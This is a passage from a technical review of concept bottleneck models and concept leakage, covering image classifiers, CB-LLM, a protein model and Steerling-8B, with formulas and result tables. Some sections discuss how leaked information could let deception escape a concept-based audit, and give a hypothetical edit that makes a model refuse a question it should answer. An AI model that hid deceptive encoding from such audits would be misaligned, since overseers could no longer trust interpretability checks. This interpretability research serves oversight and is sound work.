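Correcting concepts in a random order may also exaggerate the problem. If a model mistakes a black wing for a brown one, correcting "brown wing" first leaves the wing with no colour, a combination that may never have appeared in the output head's training data. Koh and colleagues avoided this by correcting all the wing colours together. Verghese and colleagues acknowledge that some of their partial corrections are implausible, and that real users would choose which concepts to correct.

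The new losses did not reduce accuracy in classifying species, which was 77.9% without them, 78.2% with the endpoint loss and 78.1% with both. But they made the concept estimates less accurate, raising the mean squared error from 0.141 to 0.156 with the endpoint loss and to 0.146 with both. This increase matters little to someone who wants to correct the model, but it matters more to an auditor, who relies on those estimates.

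### What makes concepts leak

Missing concepts made harm more common in both studies, and Parisini and colleagues found that they also increase leakage. They removed some of the concepts from each of five datasets, including the birds and a set of skin lesions, and measured leakage with the concepts-task and interconcept scores. Keeping 22 of the 112 bird concepts cut the accuracy of a classifier using the true concept values from 100% to 84%. Across the datasets, leakage was higher with concepts missing in 14 of 15 comparisons. An output head that was too simple had a similar effect. When they changed three artificial tasks so that a linear head could no longer solve them, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons.

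Parisini and colleagues found that giving the concept labels more weight in training reduces leakage, but only down to a minimum that depends on the type of model. The minimum was higher when concepts were unbounded scores than when they were probabilities, since unbounded scores can carry more extra information. At weights above about 10, some models failed to learn the task and others began to leak more again. High weights also didn't make up for an output head that was too simple.

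In some recent models the choice of concepts hardly matters at all. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied classifiers that get their concept labels from a vision-language model, which scores how well a phrase matches a picture. Many of these classifiers compute the concepts by multiplying the image features $h$ by a matrix $W_c$, and then compute the answer by multiplying the concepts by another matrix $W_f$. The output is therefore

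$$W_f W_c h = W h$$

for a single matrix $W$. With enough concepts, $W$ can be the same matrix that a classifier without any concepts would have learned.

Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts in a concept bottleneck model with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law. Both versions still classified over 85% of images correctly on a task with 100 classes. Such a model can list the five "concepts" that contributed most to each answer, but the list explains nothing. After a nonlinear step was added to the concept layer, accuracy was 85.5% with relevant concepts and about 25 points lower, or roughly 60%, with random strings. Guessing would give 1%. The nonlinear step therefore makes meaningless concepts less useful to the model, but the concept layer still passes on a lot of information that the concepts don't name.

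### Concept embedding models

A concept embedding model gives each concept much more room. For every image it computes two vectors per concept, $\hat{c}_i^{+}$ for "present" and $\hat{c}_i^{-}$ for "absent", along with a probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present. The output head receives the mixture

$$\hat{p}_i\,\hat{c}_i^{+} + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\,\hat{c}_i^{-}$$

A correction sets $\hat{p}_i$ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Both vectors depend on the image, so the selected vector can still carry information about the species.

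Parisini and colleagues found that these models rely heavily on leaked information. Their task accuracy correlated with how much information the vectors contained about the answer, and had no clear relation to how well the model predicted the concepts. This is consistent with earlier tests by the design's developers, in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left accuracy almost unchanged. Giving the concept labels more weight did not help, because it removed leaked information from the probabilities but increased the information the vectors held about other concepts.

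Even so, concept embedding models often respond well to corrections. Their developers train them with randomly chosen concepts set to their true values, a technique related to the gradual teacher forcing used in some language models with a concept layer. During this training, a correction always selects the vector that matches the concept's true value. Parisini and colleagues suggest that the model may therefore lower its loss by storing more information about the answer in that vector than in the other. A correction would then help because it selects the more informative vector, whatever the concept means. The researchers call this alignment leakage, and found it on the bird dataset and one artificial dataset but not on the other three.

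In these models, a rise in accuracy after a correction is poor evidence that the head uses the concept as a person would. This particular mechanism can't operate in the models of Verghese and colleagues, because a correction replaces the whole concept value with the label and leaves the residual channel unchanged.

### Do hard concepts leak more or less?

Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 is the simplest way to try to limit leakage, but researchers disagree about whether it works. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) states that hard concepts leak significantly more than soft ones, and attributes the finding to Mahinpei and colleagues.

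The argument in the original paper supports the opposite conclusion, because Mahinpei and colleagues trace all the problems they observed to soft values. In their tests with random concepts, they measured leakage by how much better soft values predicted the answer than hard ones did. They did warn that even a modest number of hard concepts can leak, and the survey may have misread that warning.

Direct comparisons also favour hard concepts. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset of four clusters of points in which the true concept gives no information about the answer. A classifier using soft concept values was right 85.6% of the time, and one using hard values was right 49.5% of the time, which is chance level. Parisini and colleagues found that hard, independently trained models had leakage scores not significantly different from zero on all the datasets where they tested them. The survey's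 claim is therefore wrong as a general statement.

Hard values reduce accuracy when uncertainty is informative. In another dataset from Lockhart and colleagues, the concept was impossible to determine for one of the two classes, so uncertainty about the concept was the best predictor of the class. Rounding cut accuracy from 99.7% to 51.9%. They raised it to 95.2% by running the concept network many times with random neurons switched off, rounding each output and averaging the results. The same method stayed at chance on the four clusters where the concept was uninformative.

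### Comparing the remedies

Independent training with hard concepts rules out the collapse to 33% that Parisini and colleagues saw in their leaky model, because the output head learns from true concept values. It needs no extra computation, but it gives up whatever accuracy leakage was providing. On the birds with all 112 concepts, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports 63.9% accuracy for a soft independent model and 70.8% for a soft joint one. Espinosa Zarlenga found that independent models also lose more accuracy as concepts go missing.

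Galliamov and colleagues propose penalizing $I(X; C)$, the information that the concept values hold about the image, while still training the model to predict the labels. The penalty is easy to add because it requires only an estimate of this information, with no extra labels or residual channel. It raised the soft joint model's accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7% on the birds and from 79.7% to as much as 86.0% on a third dataset of everyday objects and animals. It made little difference on a dataset of 50 animal species.

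The evidence that this penalty reduces leakage is weaker. Galliamov and colleagues measured leakage with the Oracle Impurity Score, which uses small networks to test how well each concept's representation predicts the other concepts. The score of the soft joint model fell from 4.69 to about 2.0. But their hard, independently trained model, which has the least opportunity to leak, scored 3.77. Parisini and colleagues had already found the score unreliable for this reason. The penalty should also reduce the information a model holds about the image, but Galliamov and colleagues report that their penalised models held more than the ordinary ones. They suggest that the ordinary models discard useful information along with the noise.

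Their correction tests are encouraging but hard to interpret. Accuracy rose steadily as they corrected more groups of concepts in the penalised models, while ordinary soft joint models dipped partway through. However, the penalised soft joint model's accuracy on the birds averaged at most 65.6% over the whole sequence of corrections, below the 72.7% they report before any correction. Accuracy that rises steadily from 72.7% cannot average 65.6%, so the two figures probably come from different training runs.

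Residual models instead give the missing information its own channel. Mahinpei and colleagues found that adding a channel was not enough. Their unlabelled component for a missing concept did not reliably learn that concept, and the named concepts still leaked. Marcou and colleagues combine a residual channel with the endpoint loss, and use the estimated covariances to update the residual after corrections. They tested this design with 22 bird concepts, and with 9 of the 85 concepts in the dataset of 50 animal species. The table gives accuracy before any correction.

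| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Concept embeddings | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Residual, without endpoint loss | 64.4% | 91.9% |
| Residual, with endpoint loss | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 64.8% | 92.5% |

With all 112 bird concepts, the hard model reached 69.6% accuracy, slightly more than the ordinary network's 68.6%. Its poor result with 22 concepts is therefore due almost entirely to the information those concepts leave out. The residual model recovers that information and still responds to corrections. Its accuracy exceeded 90% when all 22 concepts were corrected.

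The endpoint loss is essential when the residual channel is large. Marcou and colleagues increased the channel from 20 numbers to 500 and trained the model with and without the loss. Without it, correcting the concepts barely changed accuracy, because the head could get nearly everything it needed from the residual. With it, corrections helped about as much as they had with the small channel. In this design, a large channel also requires the model to estimate many more variances and covariances for each image. With 22 concepts, it estimates 903 when the residual has 20 numbers and 136,503 when it has 500.

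The right choice depends on how complete the concepts are and what people want to do with them. If the concepts cover the task, hard values with independent training lose little accuracy, and the model's decisions depend only on the labeled concepts. If important concepts are missing, a residual model with the endpoint loss is much more accurate and people can still correct it, but an auditor can no longer trace its answers to named concepts alone. The monotonic loss is useful when people will correct only some of the concepts, although it had little harm left to remove on the birds. It is too early to rely on the information penalty to prevent leakage.

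### True labels and exhaustive edits

These results are unusually clear because the researchers have a true label for every concept and can test many corrections. The labels let them know that a correction is right even when the prediction gets worse. They can test every correction when there are five concepts, but with 50 concepts, 512 random orders cover only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and the worst correction may be worse than any in the sample.

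Simulating corrections with true labels can also make them look more useful than they would be in practice. In the 112-concept version of the bird dataset, every photograph of a species has the same labels, even if a branch hides the wing. Correcting all the concepts therefore effectively gives the model the species, and a linear classifier reaches 100% accuracy from those labels. A person looking at one photograph would leave some concepts blank and get others wrong, but the simulated corrections include no such gaps or mistakes.

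The test images also closely resemble the training images. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that leakage may make corrections much less effective when inputs differ from those in training, but these experiments do not measure that risk. Because an image classifier gives only one answer per image, its results can't show how editing one concept would affect a long text in which every word depends on the words before it.

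## How concept layers are built into language models

A language model selects each token from a vocabulary of about 100,000, and no list of named concepts contains all the information needed for that choice. Knowing that a text is about sport, for example, doesn't settle whether the next word should be "goal" or "referee". Developers who build a concept layer into a language model therefore add a parallel path, not tied to named concepts, to carry the rest of the information.

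When a language model has an unnamed path alongside its named concepts, information can leak into the named concepts, and the unnamed path can also hold a copy of a named concept. The output may then depend on that copy instead of the concept that people read and edit. Image models with a large residual channel have the same problem.

### Keeping topics out of the unnamed part

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the last stage of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, to make CB-LLM. The hidden state feeds both a concept layer, with one neuron per concept, and an unsupervised layer, whose neurons have no assigned meaning. A linear output head uses both layers to score every possible next token. The concepts were broad categories of text, such as positive and negative for reviews or four topics for news stories. With so few concepts, almost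 all the information about the next word has to come through the unsupervised layer.

If that layer also holds the topic, the output head can ignore the concept neurons. Sun and colleagues try to remove the topic from it with adversarial training, in which two parts of a system train against each other. Their full loss has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_c + \mathcal{L}_t + \mathcal{L}_d + \mathcal{L}_e + \lambda R(W)$$

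The concept loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ trains the concept neurons to match the labels, and the token loss $\mathcal{L}_t$ trains the model to predict the next token. $R(W)$ shrinks the weights between concept neurons and tokens, so that each concept affects fewer tokens. Of the two adversarial losses, $\mathcal{L}_d$ trains a small linear classifier to predict the concept from the unsupervised layer, while $\mathcal{L}_e$ trains the unsupervised layer to make that classifier assign equal probability to every concept. This is close to what Espinosa Zarlenga calls localisation, since the unsupervised layer should not duplicate what the concept neurons encode.

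To test the design, Sun and colleagues set one concept neuron to 100 and the others to 0, then generated 100 tokens from the model without a prompt. They used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen category. The table compares models trained with and without the adversarial losses. Chance is what the success rate would be if the edit had no effect.

| Texts | Accuracy of concept readings, with / without | Successful edits, with / without | Chance |
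|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.4% / 96.8% | 82% / 57% | 50% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.6% / 98.3% | 95% / 69% | 50% |
| News stories | 94.4% / 94.2% | 85% / 52% | 25% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 99.2% / 99.3% | 76% / 21% | 7% |

The concept neurons were equally accurate in both versions, but edits worked much less often without the adversarial losses. An accurate reading therefore gave no indication of how much the output depended on it. (Sun and colleagues describe the weaker version as close to random, which fits the film reviews better than the other datasets.)

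The adversarial losses can still leave concept information in the unsupervised neurons, because the classifier is linear. Suppose two of these neurons, $a$ and $b$, each take the value 1 or −1, and the text is about sport when they are equal and about business when they differ. A linear classifier then minimizes its training loss by giving each topic a probability of 50%, which is the output $\mathcal{L}_e$ is meant to produce. But a linear output head can score "goal" by $a + b$, "referee" by $-a - b$, "profit" by $a - b$ and "shares" by $b - a$, and the highest-scoring word will always fit the topic. Training may never find such a code, but none of the five losses rules it out.

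A concept neuron can also hold information beyond its concept, because the token loss trains it along with the rest of the model. For example, how strongly the "sport" neuron activates could come to depend on whether the text is about football or tennis. This kind of joint training encouraged leakage in the image classifiers.

In a version of CB-LLM that classifies text, the concept labels carry information that the concept names don't describe. Sun and colleagues asked ChatGPT to propose concepts for each class and used another model to score how well each concept fits each text. They then set a concept's score to zero for every text outside the class ChatGPT had proposed it for. If "overpriced" was proposed for negative reviews, a positive review that complains about prices gets a zero for it. The label for "overpriced" therefore partly encodes the review's class, which may be one reason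 this step raised accuracy on all four datasets, by about 1 to 5 percentage points.

Removing "overpriced" from the model switched 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. Another language model classified 79% of these reviews as describing something as overpriced. The remaining 21% may be errors by that model, or reviews where the neuron represented a bad impression in general. Measures that compare a concept with its label would miss this kind of leakage, because the extra information is already in the label.

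### Training on true concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent leakage by keeping predicted concepts away from the output head during training. Their model takes a protein's amino acid sequence with a quarter of the amino acids masked and predicts the missing ones. It has 718 concepts, including electric charge and biological function. The model multiplies each concept's value by a short learned vector, and a separate network produces an "unknown" vector for each masked position. A linear output head predicts the missing amino acid from the scaled concept vectors and the unknown vector.

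The training loss has three terms: the error on the masked amino acids, the squared error on the concept values, and an orthogonality loss that reduces the cosine similarity between the known and unknown vectors. The output head learns from the true concept values, as in Koh and colleagues' independent training, and Ismail and colleagues conclude that this makes leakage impossible.

An output head trained on true concept values never receives predicted ones during training, so it cannot learn that a prediction of 0.93 means crow and 0.88 means blackbird. This removes the reward for leakage, but the predictions can still contain such differences, as Mahinpei and colleagues found with digits, and the head receives those predictions once the model is in use.

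True values also make the concepts useful to the output head, because they contain information about the masked amino acids. Aromaticity, for example, is the share of a protein's amino acids that belong to three particular types, and its true value includes the masked positions. If a protein of 100 amino acids has an aromaticity of 0.10 and only eight aromatic ones are visible, two of the masked ones must be aromatic. The unknown vector cannot provide this information because the model computes it from the visible part. This probably helps explain why the model responds well when people edit its concepts.

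The orthogonality loss only weakly prevents concept information from leaking into the unknown vector. Suppose the known vector is $(c, 0)$ and the unknown vector is $(0, c)$, where $c$ is the concept's value. Their cosine similarity is zero, which satisfies the loss, yet the concept can be read directly from the unknown vector. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that the loss does not guarantee separation and that the unknown vector can retain some concept information.

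### Steerling-8B and the sum that always comes out right

Guide Labs, a company co-founded by Ismail, built a much larger concept layer into Steerling-8B (2026), an 8-billion-parameter language model. According to the company's software page, *Steerling*, the model has 33,732 known concepts and 101,196 unknown ones. It is trained to fill in masked tokens and generates text the same way, in blocks of 64 tokens.

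The labels for the known concepts come from other models. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages, and Guide Labs clustered these tags into concepts. A smaller model then labelled the whole training text in chunks (about 150 tokens each for web pages). A "true" concept value in Steerling is therefore the smaller model's label, which can be wrong.

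For each token, the concept layer works as follows:

1. The main network produces a hidden state $h$.
2. A known head converts $h$ into a reading $k_i$ between 0 and 1 for each known concept, and an unknown head produces a reading $u_j$ for each unknown concept.
3. Each reading multiplies its concept's own learned vector, $K_i$ or $U_j$. Adding these up gives the known part $\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i$ and the unknown part $\hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j$.
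4. The residual is whatever is left over, $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$.
5. The output head receives the sum of the three parts.

In the final version, only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones enter the sums. But the result of step 5 does not depend on which concepts those are, because the residual cancels the other two parts:

$$\bar{h} = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + (h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}) = h$$

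The output head receives the original hidden state, just as it would without a concept layer. What the layer adds is an exact concept attribution. The output head is linear, so the score of a token $y$ splits into one amount for each concept and one for the residual:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot w_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot w_y) + \varepsilon \cdot w_y$$

Here $w_y$ is the list of numbers that the output head stores for that token.

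For example, suppose the hidden state has two entries, $h = (3, 1)$, and the output head stores the vectors $(1, 2)$ for token A and $(1, 0)$ for token B.

| | Known | Unknown | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (3, 1) |
| Score of token A | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Score of token B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

If the known head fails to detect its concept and outputs zero, the known part becomes $(0, 0)$ and the residual becomes $(2.5, 0.5)$. Token A then gets 3.5 points from the residual instead of 1.5, and its total is still 5. The concept disappears from the attribution but the model's output stays the same, because the layer separates the information in the hidden state into parts without limiting how much passes through.

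An edit can still change the scores if it leaves the residual fixed. If someone sets the known part to zero after the model has calculated the residual as $(0.5, 0.5)$, the output head receives $(1, 1)$ and the score of token A falls by 2 to 3, exactly as the attribution predicted. A forum post about the release, *Steerling-8B*, raises the concern that the model could appear interpretable without its concepts having a causal effect on its decisions. The example partly supports this concern. Changing a reading at the concept layer with the residual fixed does change the scores, but the model would have produced the same scores if the known head had never detected the concept.

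The split would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless, so only training can make each concept's contribution meaningful. If we call the vector $(-1, 4)$ "Roman law", like the irrelevant concepts that Tapli and colleagues gave their image classifier, the residual is $(4, -3)$. Token A then gets 7 points from Roman law and −2 from the residual, which again makes 5.

A large contribution may not affect which token scores highest. In the table, the known concept adds more points to token A than any other part does, but it adds the same number to token B. Token A leads by 2 points with or without the concept, so its probability relative to token B does not change. Explaining why the model wrote one word rather than another requires comparing each part's contributions to both words.

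An earlier version of the design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), passed only the sum of the known and unknown parts to the output head. In the example, the head would receive $(2.5, 0.5)$, and the rest of the hidden state would be lost. Information could still bypass the known concepts through the unknown ones, but only if the unknown head had learned to represent it. Guide Labs kept the residual in Steerling-8B because a comparison model without it was clearly less capable.

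The limited size of the unknown part may be one reason information ends up in the residual. To save memory, Guide Labs builds all 101,196 unknown vectors from the same 256 vectors, so the unknown part can vary in only 256 independent directions. The reported saving implies that the hidden state has about 4,000 numbers. The residual has to carry anything in the hidden state that the unknown part and the active known concepts can't express.

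### Four losses

Since the sum is always $h$, the concepts get their meaning from training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* combines four losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_{\text{concept}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_{\text{indep}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}$$

The **language modelling loss** is the error on the masked tokens. When the residual is complete, this loss does not depend on the concept readings, so minimising it favours neither accurate nor leaky concepts.

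The **concept loss** compares readings with labels. A label covers a whole chunk, so the loss first combines the readings $k_{c,t}$ for concept $c$ at every token $t$ into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_{t \in \text{chunk}} (1 - k_{c,t})$$

A 100-token chunk gets a probability of 0.87 whether one token has a reading of 0.87 and the rest have zero, or every token has a reading of 0.02. The label therefore does not determine where in the chunk the concept appears or how strongly. The model can use this flexibility to locate the concept properly, but it can also use it to encode information that the concept's name does not describe. The loss also treats a missing label as evidence that the concept is absent. If the labelling model fails to label a deceptive passage, training pushes the "deception" reading there towards zero.

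The **reconstruction loss** trains the unknown part to match $h - \hat{k}_{\text{GT}}$, where $\hat{k}_{\text{GT}}$ is the known part calculated from the labels. The unknown concepts therefore learn to store whatever the labels leave out, which in the overlooked passage would include any signs of deception in the hidden state.

The **independence loss** penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts across many tokens. It is stricter than the protein model's cosine similarity because it would catch the pair $(c, 0)$ and $(0, c)$, whose entries rise and fall together. But covariance detects only linear relationships, so the loss would miss the code with $a$ and $b$ in the CB-LLM example. The loss also did not cover the residual during the main training run. Guide Labs added a term for it in mid-training, a shorter second stage. Neither version discourages one known concept from carrying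 information about another.

### Residual dropout and teacher forcing

Two training techniques make the output depend on the concepts more than the algebra suggests. One is dropout, which randomly sets parts of the residual to zero during training. In the example, if dropout removes the whole residual, the output head receives $(2.5, 0.5)$ and token A scores 3.5 instead of 5. If the known head has also missed its concept, the output head receives only $(0.5, 0.5)$ and token A scores 1.5. The model therefore does better in training if it represents useful information as concepts. Guide Labs used a dropout rate of 0.1 at first and raised it to 0.3 in mid-training.

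Dropout discourages the model from relying on the residual but doesn't prevent it, because the whole residual is available again when people use the model. Dropout also creates a new incentive to leak, because when the residual is unreliable, putting extra information in a known concept can reduce the language modelling loss. The concept loss counteracts this, but the chunk formula shows that it still leaves the readings a lot of room to vary.

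The other technique is teacher forcing. With some probability, a training step replaces the known part with $\hat{k}_{\text{GT}}$, its value according to the labels. In those steps, encoding extra information in the predicted readings does not reduce the loss, because the output head does not receive them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents the technique partly as a defence against leakage.

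However, Guide Labs also applies teacher forcing to the unknown part, whose target is $h - \hat{k}_{\text{GT}}$. When training replaces both parts, their sum is

$$\hat{k}_{\text{GT}} + (h - \hat{k}_{\text{GT}}) = h$$

and the output head again receives the complete hidden state. Early in training, when the probability is 1 for both parts, this happens at every step. Teacher forcing then keeps the predicted readings out of the way but doesn't limit what passes through the layer.

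The protection also ends before training does. Guide Labs lowers the probability for known concepts from 1 to 0.5 during the main run and to 0 during mid-training, because the finished model must work without labels. By the end, every concept value that enters the layer is the model's own prediction, and the language modelling loss can influence it. In Koh and colleagues' terms, Steerling moves from something like independent training to joint training, while the protein model uses true concepts throughout. The drawback of using only true concepts is that the protein model's output head receives no predicted values until people start using the model.

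### An exact effect under an incomplete label

Guide Labs accepts that leakage can occur. To specify what leakage damages, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* distinguishes causal faithfulness from semantic faithfulness. Causal faithfulness means that the attribution correctly describes what a concept's internal variable does. The variable must be part of the computation, the attribution must predict the effect of changing it, and training must have prepared the model for that kind of change. Semantic faithfulness means that the concept's description accurately states what the variable encodes, and that the concepts account for enough of the output.

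On this view, leakage is a failure of semantic faithfulness. If a variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender, its label is incomplete, even though its contribution to each token's score is still exact and changing it still has the predicted effect.

This distinction is sound and useful for steering. If "sports" adds 0.7 points to the score of "he" and nothing to that of "she", removing it will halve the odds of "he" against "she", and a developer can work this out before generating any text. Guide Labs found a similar side effect in Steerling. Subtracting a concept for academic and commercial publishing lowered the scores of words such as "ISBN" and "Penguin", as intended, but raised those of "problem" and "breakpoint". The concept's vector apparently also encoded a contrast with programming, which is not reflected in its name. The company now subtracts the concept only from the scores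 of tokens that it raises.

But an edit can do harm even when we know its effect exactly. In the earlier example of risky medical questions, suppose the "harmful" concept adds ten times its value to the score of "refuse", while "help" always scores 8. At a value of 0.7, "refuse" scores 7 and the model helps. Correcting the concept to its true value of 1 adds 3 points, exactly as the attribution predicts, so causal faithfulness is perfect. But the model now refuses a question it should answer.

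The exact prediction also covers only the immediate effect on token scores. Once the model has written a different word, all the later hidden states can change. Steerling's usual steering method adds the concept's vector to hidden states at several earlier layers, rather than editing the readings in the concept layer. As in ordinary steering, the layers after that transform the result in nonlinear ways.

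To improve this method, Guide Labs added short steering phases to mid-training, with two further losses. The first pushes a concept's reading toward 1 wherever the concept's vector has been added. The second raises the probability of the words most overrepresented in texts labeled with that concept. Those words are a reasonable target for a topic such as finance, but for "deception" they might be words like "lie" and "trick", and a model that uses them more often is not necessarily more deceptive. The reading is also less informative after an edit, because the first loss trains it to rise whenever the vector is added.

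Causal faithfulness is not enough for auditing. Suppose the next token in a false statement gets a score of 5, made up of 0.1 from "deception", 1.2 from "role-play", 2.2 from unknown concepts and 1.5 from the residual. Each number is exact, but the 0.1 is reassuring only if the model encodes little of the deception under the other headings. The semantic half of Guide Labs' definition covers this condition.

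The company's tests of that half focus on whether the labels fit rather than whether they are complete. In one study, people rated how well various names fitted the words most associated with a concept in the labelled texts. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. This is good evidence that the names make sense, although it covers only 34 concepts. But the words came from the labelling model's output, so the study does not test what Steerling's own variables encode. A test for leakage would have to look for extra information in those variables, for example by checking whether the "sports" readings predict gender better than the sports labels do.

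Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that concepts account for over 84% of the contributions to token scores, but this figure includes the unknown concepts, which make up three-quarters of all the model's concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains that researchers can name these after training by looking at the tokens each one favours. An auditor searching for deception would have to rely on such names for most of the model's concepts and would have no names for the residual.

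## Measured results of steering through a concept layer

Developers' own tests of Steerling-8B and CB-LLM show that editing a concept layer can make a language model write about a chosen topic. Correcting a wrong answer this way seems harder. In an outside test of Steerling-8B on medical cases, editing concepts linked to the medical hazard worked no better than editing random ones. Leakage is one possible reason, but the test had other problems that could produce the same result.

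### Four scores for Steerling's concept layer

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives Steerling-8B four interpretability scores.

| Measure | What it compares | Score | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Concept readings with the labelling model's labels | 0.002 (lower is better) | Wrong labels, and extra information in the readings |
| Concept independence loss | The known part with the unknown part | 1.55 (lower is better) | Nonlinear links, and leakage between known concepts |
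| Concept contribution | The concepts' share of token scores with the residual's | 0.876 (at most 1) | Whether the concepts have names, or mean anything |
| Known concept alignment | A concept's name with the tokens its vector favours | 3.77 out of 5 | What makes the reading rise or fall |

The concept loss is hard to interpret because almost all known concepts are absent from any given passage, so a model that always predicts "absent" is right about most of them. Guide Labs also reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts, which is better evidence that the readings follow the labels. But a reading can follow its label closely and still leak, as when readings of 0.93 and 0.88 both correctly indicated a black wing.

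Concept contribution adds up the sizes of the known and unknown contributions to a token's score and divides by the total including the residual:

$$\frac{|\hat{k} \cdot w_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot w_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot w_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot w_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot w_y|}$$

In the earlier two-number example, token A's concept contribution is 3.5/5, or 0.70. With the "Roman law" vector, which added 7 points while the residual subtracted 2, the contribution is 7/9, or 0.78, so the meaningless concept scores higher. The measure also doesn't show how much of Steerling's 0.876 comes from named concepts.

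The independence score uses the same formula as the independence training loss, so it misses the same nonlinear codes. It compares only the known and unknown totals, so it would also miss signs of deception in the "role-play" reading.

Guide Labs measures known concept alignment by having another language model rate how well the tokens that a concept's vector raises most fit the concept's name. No training loss directly rewards this match, so a score of 3.77 is good evidence that the vectors raise suitable words. The score doesn't show what affects the concept readings. For example, a "sports" vector could raise "goal" and "referee" even if the "sports" reading also depended on gender.

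In smaller models, all four scores improved as Guide Labs used more computing power. Trends fitted to those models predicted that Steerling-8B would have a concept contribution of 0.92 and an alignment of 3.87, both slightly better than its actual scores, and an independence loss of 2.19, which is worse than its actual score. Guide Labs concludes that models trained this way become more interpretable as they grow. The scores support this for the properties they measure, but none of them measures leakage into the known readings.

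### What happened when the training changed

Guide Labs chose much of Steerling's design by training models with about 1.5 billion parameters and changing one setting at a time. Removing the residual raised concept contribution to 1, because nothing else could then contribute to the token scores. But the model became clearly worse at predicting text. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Random guessing would score 25%.

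By contrast, Guide Labs found that removing the residual from Steerling-8B after training had only a small effect on several benchmarks. These results are compatible because Steerling-8B was trained with a residual, and dropout had prepared it to work without parts of that residual. Multiple-choice benchmarks may also miss the loss of information that the model needs to write fluently.

The teacher-forcing experiment is the closest to the image studies of joint training. Training continued to replace predicted concept values with true ones half the time in one model, and stopped doing so completely in another. Both models did equally well on ordinary language tasks, but known-concept alignment rose to about 3.7 in the first model and levelled off near 2.6 in the second.

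This fits the earlier finding that concepts can lose their intended meaning when they train together with the output head. It is only indirect evidence of leakage, because alignment describes a concept's vector, not the information in its readings. Timing also seems to matter, since alignment rose slightly, from 3.73 to 3.77, when Guide Labs phased out the true values during Steerling-8B's mid-training, after the concepts had formed.

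Another problem appeared only in the full-size model. The independence loss stayed near zero for the first two-thirds of pretraining, then rose to about 2.7, which means the known and unknown parts had started to carry overlapping information. Guide Labs attributes the rise to two changes that coincided with it: training was hiding most of the input tokens, and the output head was receiving more predicted concept values and fewer true ones. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on timing within a single run.

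Concept contribution rose during the same period, so a larger share of the output can come from concepts even as they become less distinct. Mid-training lowered the independence loss from 1.91 to 1.55, still well above its early level. Turning down a known concept may therefore leave the same information in the unknown part.

### Turning a concept up

To turn up concept $c$, Guide Labs adds its vector to the hidden state of every token that the model has not yet filled in, from a chosen layer onwards:

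$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma e_c, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\tau}{\max_y\,(e_c \cdot w_y)}$$

Here $e_c$ is the concept's vector scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is a target that is the same for every concept. The division evens out differences between concepts, so if the finance vector raises its top token by 0.5 points per unit and the sarcasm vector raises its own by only 0.1, sarcasm gets five times the strength. This calibration accounts only for the vector's direct effect on the output head, although the vector also passes through the remaining layers.

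Guide Labs tested the method on 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and another language model rated the result from 0 to 2 on both how strongly it expressed the concept and its text quality. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is high only if both are. For comparison, Guide Labs also put the concept's name and description in the prompt instead of editing the model.

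| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but prompting scored higher overall because its text was much better. Steering lowered text quality by only 0.14 points compared with no steering, although Guide Labs calls the loss substantial. Most of the gap in quality between the two methods came from prompting improving the text, perhaps by giving the model a clear subject.

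For about a third of the concepts, the reading stayed near zero no matter how strongly Guide Labs added the concept's vector. The company says this happened because it trained the model without added concept vectors. The failure is possible in Steerling because the concept's vector and the known head, which computes the reading, are separate parameters. Adding the vector raises the reading only if the known head responds to the resulting change in the hidden state. Galeone and colleagues found a similar split between detection and control in an ordinary model.

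Mid-training therefore included the steering phases described earlier, and steering then scored 1.148, close to prompting's 1.156. But the prompting score was measured before mid-training, which also improved the model on many other tasks. Prompting may have improved too, so it is unclear whether steering has caught up.

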